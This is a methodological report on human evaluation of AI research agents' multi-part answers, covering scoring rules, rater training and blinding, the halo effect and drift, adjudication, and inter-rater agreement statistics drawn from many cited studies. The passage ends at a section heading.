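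The main argument for partial credit is that it shows progress. An agent that used to answer two parts of a query and now answers three has improved, even if its success rate is still zero. In the *Mind2Web 2* results, Claude Research and Operator had the same success rate, and only partial completion showed a difference between them.

Full success also becomes harder as queries gain more parts. If an agent gets each part right 90% of the time, and the parts are independent, it gets all of them right 81% of the time with two parts, 66% with four and 43% with eight. The success rate may therefore drop on a new test only because its queries have more parts.

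A strict measure is also sensitive to grading mistakes, because one wrong mark can turn a perfect answer into a failure, while barely changing an average. When *Mind2Web 2* tested its judge, a person repeated 720 of the checks by hand. A second review attributed 27 errors (3.75%) to that person, but an experienced developer of such judges made the final decision, which may have favoured the judge. At that error rate, with independent errors, a rater who makes six checks has about a 20% chance of getting at least one wrong. With 34 checks, the average in *Mind2Web 2*, the chance is about 73%.

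On the other hand, many users need every part. The buyer asked for the revenues, the comparison and the reason in order to choose a supplier, and W leaves that choice entirely to the buyer. Partial credit also lets an agent score well by doing only the easy parts. An agent that handled every query as it did the one in W would average 4.0 under the ceiling rule without ever giving a recommendation.

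A study can report both partial credit and full success, because both can be calculated from the same marks without further grading. Partial credit is the better measure for deciding what to fix, and full success is closer to what matters to someone who relies on the answer.

### What to report beside the mean

A mean of 4 sounds as if most answers are nearly perfect, but it places almost no limit on how many of them are. These three invented agents all have a mean of exactly 4:

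| Agent | Scores of 5 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 3 | Scores of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Third | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The share of 5s could be anything from zero to 75%. The first agent never gives a complete answer, and the third fails completely a quarter of the time. The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although a user may care far more about the latter if only a 5 is ready to use.

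A report should therefore show how many answers received each score, especially the share of 5s and the share of 1s and 2s. Sumit and colleagues partly do this. In their human study, the mean score was 6.48 out of 10, 61% of the 191 answers averaged at least 6, 37% averaged at least 7, and four answers averaged below 4. Each answer's result is an average of four scores, so very high and very low results are less common than among the individual scores.

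The distribution still doesn't show which faults the answers have, so the report also needs the share of answers that cover every part, the share with a serious contradiction, and the average synthesis score among the queries that call for synthesis. For weighted checklists, it also needs separate results for the mandatory criteria, because Sharma and colleagues point out that an overall score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or only a lack of polish.

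The report should also include the scoring rule and explain how it treats wrong parts, half marks and criteria that don't apply. Readers can then use the marks for each part to recalculate the scores under a different rule. For example, a reader who thinks a contradiction should fail an answer could change X's 4.5 to a 1 without having the answer graded again.

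## Choosing, training and instructing the raters

The scores for W, X and Y are those a rater would give if they noticed every fault. Real raters miss faults, get tired and interpret the same rubric differently. The people running a study can reduce these problems, but every safeguard takes time or money.

### Experts or general raters

General raters can mark completeness and consistency, but judging whether a new factory justifies a three-year contract takes some knowledge of purchasing. It therefore makes sense to reserve experts for grading the reasoning.

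Experts usually charge more, and they may also work more slowly. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, report how long people spent rating a Google research system that analyses data from wearable devices and medical records. Dividing the hours by the number of ratings gives rough averages:

| Raters | What they rated | Ratings | Hours | Minutes per rating |
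|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Answers to medical questions | 1,700 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Users | Conversations about health goals | 3,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Physicians | Interpretations of health data | 300 | 77 | 15 |
| Health coaches | Conversations about health goals | 750 | 270 | 22 |

Health coaches spent about twice as long as users on each conversation, although the two groups may have had different questions to answer. The type of material made a bigger difference, with users spending twenty times as long on a conversation as on a single answer.

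Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on their own specialities. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and the experts got only 60.8% of these right, although they knew their full pay depended on passing. Four in five test claims were unsupported, so the experts must have misjudged at least 24% of those. Their task was harder than checking an answer against a tool record, because they had to search the wider literature.

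Even a small gap in expertise may matter. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts working near their speciality deferred to a model's judgement more often than those working within it.

Researchers could easily add hidden tests to a study of agents' answers. For example, they could include a copy of a good answer with a planted contradiction, like the one in X, to check whether a rater can find it. However, raters would spend time on answers that don't count towards the results.

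Researchers also need a rule for dropping raters, or they might unintentionally keep the ones who agree with them. The 46 raters in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they graded and earned $35 an hour. A separate team recruited them and could exclude people only on grounds that did not involve the measures under study, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with other raters. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. Excluding raters for low agreement would be a poor rule in a study that reports agreement, because it removes some of the disagreement the study is supposed to measure.

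### Scored examples and reference answers

Before they start, raters need the list of parts, the level descriptions and a few scored examples with reasons. W, X, Y and Z would make a good set for the buyer's query, because each of the first three has a different fault. The set also needs borderline cases. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, two people gave a 5 to every answer that a model judge had scored 4. The judge may have been too strict, but the two people agreed almost perfectly, so comparing only their scores would not have revealed the discrepancy. Showing raters a strong 4 beside an answer that barely earns a 5 would make the boundary between the two levels clearer.

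A reference answer saves raters from working everything out themselves, but they can still disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) gave 15 Korean speakers a one-to-five rubric, a reference answer worth 5 and half an hour of training. The two people who scored each model response differed by one point on 30.7% of responses and by more than two points on 17.1%. They usually agreed about which responses were poor, but often disagreed about the good ones. Every rater had a reference answer, so the study can't show whether it helped.

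A single reference answer can also mislead raters, because a rater who has just read Z may mark down a well-argued case for Firm A. For part 4, showing two good answers that recommend different firms is safer, though someone then has to write and check both.

### Practice rounds

Practice shows where the rubric is unclear. If half the raters count X's recommendation as an answer to part 4 and half don't, the rubric writer can add a rule and have the raters try it on new answers. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, used this procedure. Two people independently labelled a pilot set, and the researchers used the disagreements to revise the guidelines, repeating the pilot until agreement was stable.

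Two newcomers also applied the finished guidelines to 30 cases. This is a valuable check because people who have discussed every disagreement may agree for reasons that aren't in the written rubric.

Preparation can take a large share of the budget. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), which had people grade models' replies to prompts such as requests for counselling, gives a breakdown:

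| Stage | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration | 40 | $2,500 |
| Reviewer training | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main grading | 163 | $6,528 |

The first two stages took a quarter of the hours and 38% of the money. Reviewers' agreement with the experts' labels rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points between two rounds of grading, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 7.8 points. Without an untrained comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from training rather than familiarity with the task.

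Training adds relatively little to raters' time when each item takes a long time to grade. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave three experts a two-hour session with five practice items and a calibration round. The experts then compared 40 pairs of evaluation plans and code that AI systems had written for testing agents, but did not grade agents' answers. Each pair took 68 minutes on average, so each expert spent about 45 hours on the main task, and the training added about 4% to that time.

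That figure would be a poor guide for planning a study of answers. The experts' instructions allowed 15 to 20 minutes to study the agent, then 20 to 30 minutes for each plan and its code. People judging a web agent's answers in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took about four minutes each. The best way to estimate rating time is to measure it during the practice round, using the rubric, tool records and interface that raters will have later.

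### What to hide from raters

Raters should not know which agent wrote an answer. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, swapped the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" between texts. On most criteria, judges favoured whichever text was labelled "Human-authored". The labels had less effect on judgements of clarity and coherence, perhaps because a judge can point to a confusing sentence. A well-known agent's name could similarly affect its scores, although literary style probably leaves more room for prejudice than a list of revenues.

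Removing the agent's name from the answer may not be enough, because the tool record or a distinctive layout can also identify the agent. Someone has to remove identifying details from the records without deleting anything raters need.

Raters should also not see other verdicts until they have finished their own. The interface in *GANDR* hid the model judge's score and the system's name. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, saved each label as soon as it was entered so that no rater could see another's verdict first.

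### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly on one trait tended to rate him highly on the others. In the invented example, Y reads smoothly and gets its facts right, so a rater who likes it may also score it highly for synthesis.

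Language models show a similar effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model. This shifted the language model's verdicts by 12 to 13 percentage points.

The effect is harder to demonstrate in human scores. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) had people compare human and AI tutors without knowing which was which. The raters' scores on four criteria tended to rise and fall together. According to the study, the criteria may overlap by definition, raters may fail to separate them, or both. The scores may also move together because a good tutor is good in several ways.

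An experiment on agents' answers could separate these explanations by having one group of raters score Z for completeness and another score X, which covers the same parts but contradicts itself. If X scored lower, the contradiction must have affected a judgement that it should not affect. No such experiment on multi-part answers seems to have appeared yet.

### Marks first, then a total

Raters who mark the parts before giving a total have less room to rely on a general impression. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. Raters either scored a whole summary or marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the clause marks. Three people judged each of 120 summaries by each method, though not always the same three. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters'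 scores fell from 18.5 with whole-summary scoring to 6.8 with clause marking for summaries of stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of medical articles.

Some of that improvement comes from averaging many marks, which tends to cancel out individual slips. Different people also rated the stories in the two conditions. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the gain was in precision and in showing where the errors were. The finer method takes longer on a long text, but a multi-part answer may have only five parts to mark.

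A total given first can also hide serious faults. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall quality scores gave too little weight to factual errors. It also confirmed that raters are open to priming, meaning that what they see or do first can affect later judgements. The order of questions on a form may therefore change the scores, so it should be the same for every rater.

If a rater may adjust the total afterwards, as Sumit and colleagues allowed, the form should require a note specific enough for others to judge whether the change was fair. "Felt weak" would be too vague. A useful note for W might read, "Lowered by 0.5 because the missing recommendation was the purpose of the query."

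Raters' notes can also reveal faults that the rubric has no category for. Komoravolu and Mrini (2025), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, had ten professional annotators test a travel planner and an agent that writes encyclopedia articles. The annotators scored each conversation with a rubric and added free-text notes. The researchers grouped the notes by topic and found that seven of the ten annotators had complained that the travel planner lost track of context or was inconsistent. The human rounds took days, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an automated tester, but the annotators had to invent users and hold the conversations as well as grade them.

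### Length, citations and polish

A long answer with many references looks thorough even if the references are useless. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models that search the web and preferred those with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with effects on preference of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively in the study's statistical model.

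Researchers may be less impressed than ordinary users by a large number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed experts' choices between pairs of answers to scientific questions. In 12,249 comparisons, more citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, while a wider variety of sources slightly raised it. Length had no significant effect in that set but a strong one in a second set of only 169 comparisons. The experts could open the cited sources, which may explain part of the difference from ordinary users. They chose between whole answers, so the results don't show how length would affect a score for each part.

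To avoid being misled, raters can open the source behind an important claim instead of counting references. For the buyer's query, one trade article that explains B's growth is more useful than ten links to company home pages.

### Two ways to lighten the reading

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) is a website that shows raters two anonymous research agents' reports side by side, with each agent's steps. Raters choose the better report, and can also vote individual steps up or down and highlight passages to approve or criticise. In a trial, 17 students and researchers compared reports on 176 queries, voted on 1,281 steps and highlighted 593 passages. They averaged fewer than two highlights per report, so they left most of the text unmarked.

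The trial didn't measure whether highlighting saved time or made judgements more accurate, and agreement among raters about the reports was low. It showed that people can dislike an agent's steps and still like its report. The agent whose reports ranked first had the lowest approval for its steps, at 75% against about 90% for the other two. Its step messages were often abstract or minimal, so raters may have been judging how well it displayed its work.

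*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) gave raters less to consider by limiting each comparison to one criterion: friendliness, clear communication or whether the agent resolved the request. Six people compared pairs of records from customer-service agents that use tools. The criteria's definitions also covered what to ignore. The one for friendliness included the instruction to "judge the manner, not whether the request was resolved". Raters had to choose one record from each pair and say whether they were guessing, leaning or certain.

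All three raters agreed on 51% of the 150 pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They agreed more often when all three felt certain. No raters judged several criteria at once for comparison, so the study doesn't show that separating the criteria helps. A rater who judges three criteria on separate occasions may also have to read the same record three times.

Krishna and colleagues found that links from a summary to its source were useful only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its source. Checking a random half of the clauses worked better, ranking the summaries in nearly the same order as checking all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). Raters could likewise check only a sample of the minor facts in a long report, but they would need to check every fact that its conclusion depends on.

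### Fatigue and drift

Raters' standards can change during a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Runs of the same label also tended to become more common, which could be a sign that the students were labelling without much thought.

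The cause is uncertain. The students worked faster as the project went on, but speed did not predict disagreement. The time between their labels did. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines. The students couldn't see each other's labels, but those who worked at the same time may have been sitting together, which would inflate the 0.98 figure.

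Hidden repeats can measure drift directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers and unknowingly saw 80 of them twice. One person gave the same label both times for 61 of the sentences, and the other did so for 67. Together they changed their labels on a fifth of the repeats, so they can't be expected to agree perfectly with other raters.

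The second person also called more sentences "annoying" in the later of two batches, which they labelled on different days. The rate among recent papers was 5.6% in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, and it was steady within each batch. This suggests that raters should reread the scored examples at the start of every session, not only during training.

Grading answers in random order keeps drift in the raters' strictness from biasing the comparison between agents. If raters grade all of Agent 1's answers in the first week and all of Agent 2's in the second, and become stricter in the second week, the change will look like a difference in quality. Mixing the answers spreads the change across both agents. Drift can still shift the mean score, so a rise from 3.6 to 3.9 between two separate studies could come from more lenient raters.

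### Settling differences

Suppose the rubric caps the score at 2 for any answer with a serious contradiction. Three raters score X independently and give it 4, 4 and 2, because only the third noticed the contradiction. The right score is 2, but the average is 3.3 and the majority score is 4. Averaging and majority voting take little effort, but both let two raters' oversight outweigh a correct observation.

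Raters may also fail to reach a majority. For one set of questions in *MemArena*, three raters each chose from five labels, and all three chose different labels on 14 of 200 items.

In later adjudication, another person reviews the cases raters disagreed on. *ADRA-Bank* (2025) used this method to build test material for academic research agents, though not to score answers. Two experts worked independently on each item, and a senior colleague compared their versions and settled differences through structured discussion. The extra work depends on how often raters disagree. If three raters each spend ten minutes on each of 100 answers, the grading takes 50 hours. Adjudicating 20 of them for 15 minutes each adds five hours.

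Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence for reviewing experts' verdicts a second time. After the experts had judged claims alone, AI systems checked the same claims and had to supply evidence when they disagreed with the recorded verdict. An expert then decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden test claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. The experts had help from increasingly capable systems and saw disputed claims again, so the gain doesn't show what human adjudication would achieve by itself. But it suggests that an adjudicator should see each side's evidence as well as the scores.

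In joint scoring, a panel discusses each answer and agrees on one score. The person who noticed X's contradiction can point it out immediately, but a confident or senior member can also sway the others. A panel of three takes at least as many working hours as three people grading alone, and it produces no independent scores for measuring agreement. No study in this report compared panels with later adjudication on the same answers.

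Independent grading followed by adjudication seems the better default, with panel discussion kept for practice rounds. The rule for which answers go to adjudication should be set before grading starts. On a one-to-five scale, it could cover any answer whose scores differ by two points or more, and any answer in which only some raters reported a serious contradiction. If a rater missed a fact, the adjudicator can correct the score. If the raters have seen the same facts and still disagree about whether the new factory justifies a long contract, averaging their scores is fairer than declaring one of them wrong. The original scores should stay on file in either case.

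## Measuring how far raters agree

Two raters each score the same six answers from one to five:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second rater | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Absolute agreement is the extent to which raters give the same answer the same score. The two raters have poor absolute agreement because their scores never match. Their rank agreement, the extent to which raters put answers in the same order, is perfect. The second rater shows greater severity, a steady tendency to score lower than other raters.

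Which kind of agreement matters depends on how people use the scores. The first rater's average is 3.5 and the second's is 2.5, so if a company releases an agent only when it averages at least 3, the decision depends on which rater it uses. A developer who only wants to find the worst of the six answers could use either rater's scores.

### Four measures

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure:

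percentage agreement = answers that get the same score from every rater ÷ all answers

Percent agreement, the share of answers to which raters give the same score, is 0% for the six answers. It is easy to understand, but it counts a 4 and a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 and a 5, and raters who guess will sometimes match by chance.

Kappa takes luck into account. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-AgentBench*, a test of tool-using agents, give the standard formula:

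κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of matches, and P_e is the share expected if each rater handed out their own scores at random. For the six answers P_e is 22%, so kappa is −0.29, which is worse than chance. This version still ignores the size of a disagreement. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares it, so that a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

quadratic-weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

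The two raters always differ by one point, so their average squared difference is 1. Pairing their scores at random would give an average of 2.83, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1/2.83 = 0.65.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, which *RedactionBench* (2026) sets out for a task with two labels:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For scores, both can be average squared differences. D_e is estimated from all the scores pooled together, regardless of who gave them. For the six answers, D_e is 2.55 and alpha is 0.61. *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that alpha works with any number of raters, with ordered scales and with missing scores.

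The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in scores into three amounts: V_answers for real differences between answers, V_raters for differences in severity, and V_rest for everything else. Two versions matter here:

ICC(2,1) = V_answers ÷ (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

ICC(3,1) = V_answers ÷ (V_answers + V_rest)

In ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), the 2 and the 3 refer to different statistical models, and the 1 means that the figure describes a single score. For the six answers, the three amounts are 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so ICC(2,1) is 0.69 and ICC(3,1) is 1.00. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, while ICC(3,1) ignores severity and is close to a measure of rank agreement. Unlike Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order, ICC(3,1) also falls if one rater spreads scores more widely than another.

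Statisticians call the kind of rater agreement that ICC(3,1) measures "consistency". For multi-part answers, the word can also mean that the parts don't contradict each other, so a study that reports "consistency of 0.46" needs to define the term.

### Choosing a measure for a one-to-five scale

Quadratic-weighted kappa suits two raters scoring the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha is better for more raters or missing scores. If the same people score everything, reporting both a consistency ICC and an absolute-agreement ICC is more informative, because the gap between them shows how much differences in rater severity reduce agreement. Unweighted kappa is best kept for yes-or-no marks, such as whether an answer covers a part of the question.

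The ICC and the version of alpha above assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Alpha also has a version for ordered categories that avoids this assumption.

Researchers often use fixed thresholds to describe agreement. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), for example, calls an alpha of at least 0.667 moderate and one of at least 0.8 strong. Such labels need care because quite different patterns of scores can produce the same coefficient.

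### When most answers get the same score

Suppose two raters check 100 answers for serious contradictions. Both find none in 90 of them, and each flags a different five of the other ten, so they agree on 90% of the answers. But each rater clears 95% of the answers, so chance alone would produce 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement, and kappa is −0.05. If both had flagged 45 answers, both had cleared another 45, and each had flagged a different five of the last ten, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

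An uneven split between passes and fails lowered kappa in the study by Guo and colleagues. Three experts marked 60 answers from a tool-using agent as pass or fail, taking about two and a half minutes over each, and all three agreed on 86.67% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.671. These figures imply that roughly 84% of the individual verdicts fell in one of the two categories. With an even split, the same number of unanimous verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.82.

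Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), which tests the consistency of chatbots that play a person, used AC1 for this reason. Five people labelled 200 chatbot replies, and the average AC1 between pairs of people was 0.885. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, people graded search results, and few documents answered the question completely. Agreement on whether a document did so was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1.

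For the 100 answers above, AC1 is high, at 0.89, even though the two raters did not agree on any contradiction. Kappa reflects this lack of agreement. For a rare and serious fault, a study should also report how many of the flagged answers both raters flagged, which here is none out of ten.

Crowding affects numerical scores too. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated evidence and explanations for German fact-checks from 0 to 10. For the coherence of the explanations, alpha was −0.043, although 92% of the paired scores were within one point and the average gap was only 0.46. AC2, the weighted version of AC1, ranged from 0.653 to 0.877 across the six criteria. The study's explanation for the low alphas, that the scores hardly varied, seems right. Still, the low alpha for coherence is a reason for caution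 in ranking the explanations, because scores differed no more between explanations than between the two raters.

### Ten people, 191 answers

Sumit and colleagues' study of novels gives the most detailed agreement figures for multi-part answers. The first version of their system answered 1,119 questions, and a model judge marked 191 of the answers as contradicting the reference or being about the wrong events. The final version answered those questions again, and ten people scored the new answers from 1 to 10 under the ceiling rule.

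Six of the ten raters were readers who knew the stories. They worked in two groups of three, one covering six books and the other eight, and each rater scored the answers alone. The other four raters, from a university English department, discussed the answers for all 14 books as a panel and gave each answer one joint score. Each answer received three individual scores and one panel score, for a total of 764 scores.

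| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | One score, absolute | 0.22 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28) |
| ICC(2,1) | One score, absolute | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,1) | One score, rank | 0.46 |
| ICC(2,4) | Mean of four scores, absolute | 0.62 |
| ICC(3,4) | Mean of four scores, rank | 0.77 |

The two single-score ICCs show that differences in raters' severity account for more of the variation in scores (37%) than real differences between answers do (29%). Everything else accounts for the remaining 34%.

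The panel's average score was 4.7, and the two most lenient pool members averaged 7.7. Given the overall mean of 6.48, the remaining member must have averaged about 5.8. The gap was widest on clear failures. For the *Persuasion* answer that explained the wrong event, the lenient members gave 6.25 and 7.5, while the third member and the panel both gave 1.0. When Sumit and colleagues sorted the scores into the rubric's eight bands, from "fails" to "flawless", Fleiss' kappa was only 0.07, because a difference in leniency counts as a full disagreement whenever it moves a score into another band.

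| Pair | Spearman's rank correlation | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two lenient members | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| First lenient member and third member | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| First lenient member and panel | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Second lenient member and third member | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Second lenient member and panel | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Third member and panel | 0.79 | 0.64 |

For example, the first lenient member and the panel ordered the answers fairly similarly (0.60) but agreed poorly on the scores themselves (0.24). Sumit and colleagues conclude that the annotators rank the answers alike and differ mainly in how much they deduct. This slightly overstates the agreement on ranking. The two lenient members scored at a similar level but had a rank correlation of only 0.31, so they often disagreed about which answers were better.

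The study's figures have several limitations. The raters knew which answer came from the system, and seeing the same reference answer may have brought their scores closer together. Four people decided the panel's score jointly, which probably makes it steadier than one person's, but the calculations treat it as a single score. Each "member" in the table is two people, one from each pool, so a member's apparent severity is a blend. All 191 questions were ones that the first version had got wrong, and the system searched a single book, so agreement about a tool-using agent's answers to ordinary requests could be higher or lower.

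### What averaging gains

The mean of four scores was far more reliable than a single score, and a short derivation shows why. Take the total variation in single scores as 1. If r is the reliability of one score, then r of the variation is real difference between answers and 1 − r is noise. Averaging k independent scores leaves the real differences alone but divides the noise by k:

reliability of the mean = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

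This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With k = 4, it gives 1.16/1.87 = 0.62 for r = 0.29 and 1.84/2.38 = 0.77 for r = 0.46. Both match the published figures for the mean. The formula also works for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where at least three people graded each document. It predicts 0.80 for the mean of three grades from the single-grade alpha of 0.571, and the published ICC for the mean is 0.802.

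| Scores per answer | Absolute agreement (from 0.29) | Rank agreement (from 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about ten raters per answer for absolute agreement, or five for rank agreement. Collecting ten scores for each of the 191 answers would require 1,146 more scores than the study collected. Removing the differences in severity between raters, if possible, would reduce the number of scores needed, because it would raise the reliability of one score from 0.29 to 0.46, about as much as doubling the number of raters.

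Which column applies depends on which raters score which answers. If the same people grade every answer from two agents, a severe rater lowers both averages equally, and rank agreement is enough to compare the agents. *DRBench Pro* (2026) used this design on a small scale. Ten doctoral-level annotators shared the rating of 72 reports by six research agents on 12 queries, and the same three people rated all six reports on a query. A severe trio would have lowered all six scores together. Scores on different queries aren't comparable in the same way, because they may come from different trios.

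The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the existing ones and make independent mistakes. If nine of ten raters miss the contradiction in X, their average score will be very stable but too high.

### Agreement by criterion

Agreement on an overall score can hide large differences in how far raters agree on each quality. Granqvist and colleagues give the most relevant breakdown, because their five experts graded a tool-using agent. The other studies are further from that task. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, people rated meeting summaries. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), four experts judged computer-written reports on medical images. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) had three of the paper's own authors rate 75 requests to a spreadsheet agent on a scale of one to five. Completeness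 in that study meant that the request included the details needed to carry it out.

| Study | Measure | Completeness | Other qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granqvist and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.63 | Relevance, clarity and scope: 0.12 to 0.27 |
| *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* | Alpha | 0.81 | Factuality 0.84, relevance 0.76 |
| *Scaling medical imaging report generation* | Average of three correlations | 0.56 | Factual accuracy: slightly lower |
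| Uniyal and colleagues | Correlation | 0.70 | Complexity 0.89, human-likeness 0.49 |

The rows are not comparable with each other, because correlations ignore differences in how severely raters grade and unweighted kappa does not. Within each row, agreement on completeness is fairly high but not always the highest. This supports using a fixed list of parts, which gives raters something definite to look for. None of the four studies reports agreement on synthesis or cross-part consistency.

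Combining criteria can make agreement look better than it is. When Granqvist and colleagues pooled all four qualities, Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, although the four separate figures average only about 0.3. As they explain, pooling adds the differences between qualities to the calculation. If most answers are clear and many are incomplete, agreement on that general pattern raises kappa even if raters disagree about which answers are unclear.

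Low agreement can also indicate a fault in the rubric. Out of 30 answers, one of the five experts found one in which the agent fell short of its intended scope, while another found 13. That gap is too wide to come from occasional mistakes, and the study attributes it to different readings of the rubric.

The five experts also each graded five of the answers twice. They gave the same mark both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. This inconsistency limits how closely two experts can agree, though five repeated answers per expert are too few for precise figures.

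Human raters seem to agree moderately to well on whole research reports. Han and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.74 between raters, who preferred the same report in 79% of pairs. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), raters agreed on 68.44% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. That study deliberately gave its raters only basic criteria, which may partly explain the lower figure, but its reports and raters were also different.

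High agreement on a criterion doesn't show that raters judged it separately from the other criteria. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which one person's scores for coherence and relevance were at least as closely related as two people's scores for the same quality.

### Correcting for severity

The simplest correction is to compare each rater's average with the overall average and shift their scores by the difference. For the six answers at the start, subtracting half a point from each of the first rater's scores and adding half a point to each of the second's makes their scores identical. This works only if the raters scored the same answers or answers of similar quality. It can also push a score beyond the end of the scale.

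Many-facet Rasch models are a more careful way to do the same thing. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply one to summaries that people had scored from one to five on four qualities. For each pair of neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model assumes:

log(probability of c + 1 ÷ probability of c) = answer quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for c

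Criterion severity accounts for criteria on which high scores are rare, and the threshold accounts for steps on the scale that are harder to reach than others. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the criterion severity and the threshold between 3 and 4 are both 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 is about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the ratio is about 1.6 (e^0.5).

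A program estimates all of these quantities together from the full set of scores, so the quality estimate for each answer no longer depends on whether its rater was lenient or strict. This requires some overlap in the answers that raters score. In the study of novels, the two pools had no books in common, but the panel scored all 14, which links the pools.

The same kind of model can correct for other rater habits. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses it to adjust human scores of AI-written summaries for both severity and centrality, the tendency to avoid both ends of the scale.

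Hashemi and colleagues modelled each rater's preferences. They had 24 professional annotators rate conversations with IT help assistants, some of which worked from retrieved web pages. The annotators rated overall satisfaction and answered eight narrower questions, all on a scale from 1 to 4. A language model answered the same questions, and a small neural network learned to predict each annotator's ratings. Some of the network's settings were shared across annotators, and others were specific to each one. On 223 real conversations, the typical error in predicted satisfaction was 0.42 points with the personal settings and 0.60 without them.

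A second experiment separates two reasons why annotators differ. This time the network also saw each annotator's own answers to the eight narrower questions:

| Adjustment for the individual annotator | Typical error | Correlation with the actual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Rescaling that keeps the predicted order | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Full personal settings | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Rescaling corrects for differences in how annotators use the rating scale. It removed nearly all of the avoidable error but recovered only half of the lost correlation. The other half was presumably lost because annotators weigh the qualities differently, which rescaling cannot correct. For example, some may care more about citations than about brevity.

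### What a correction cannot repair

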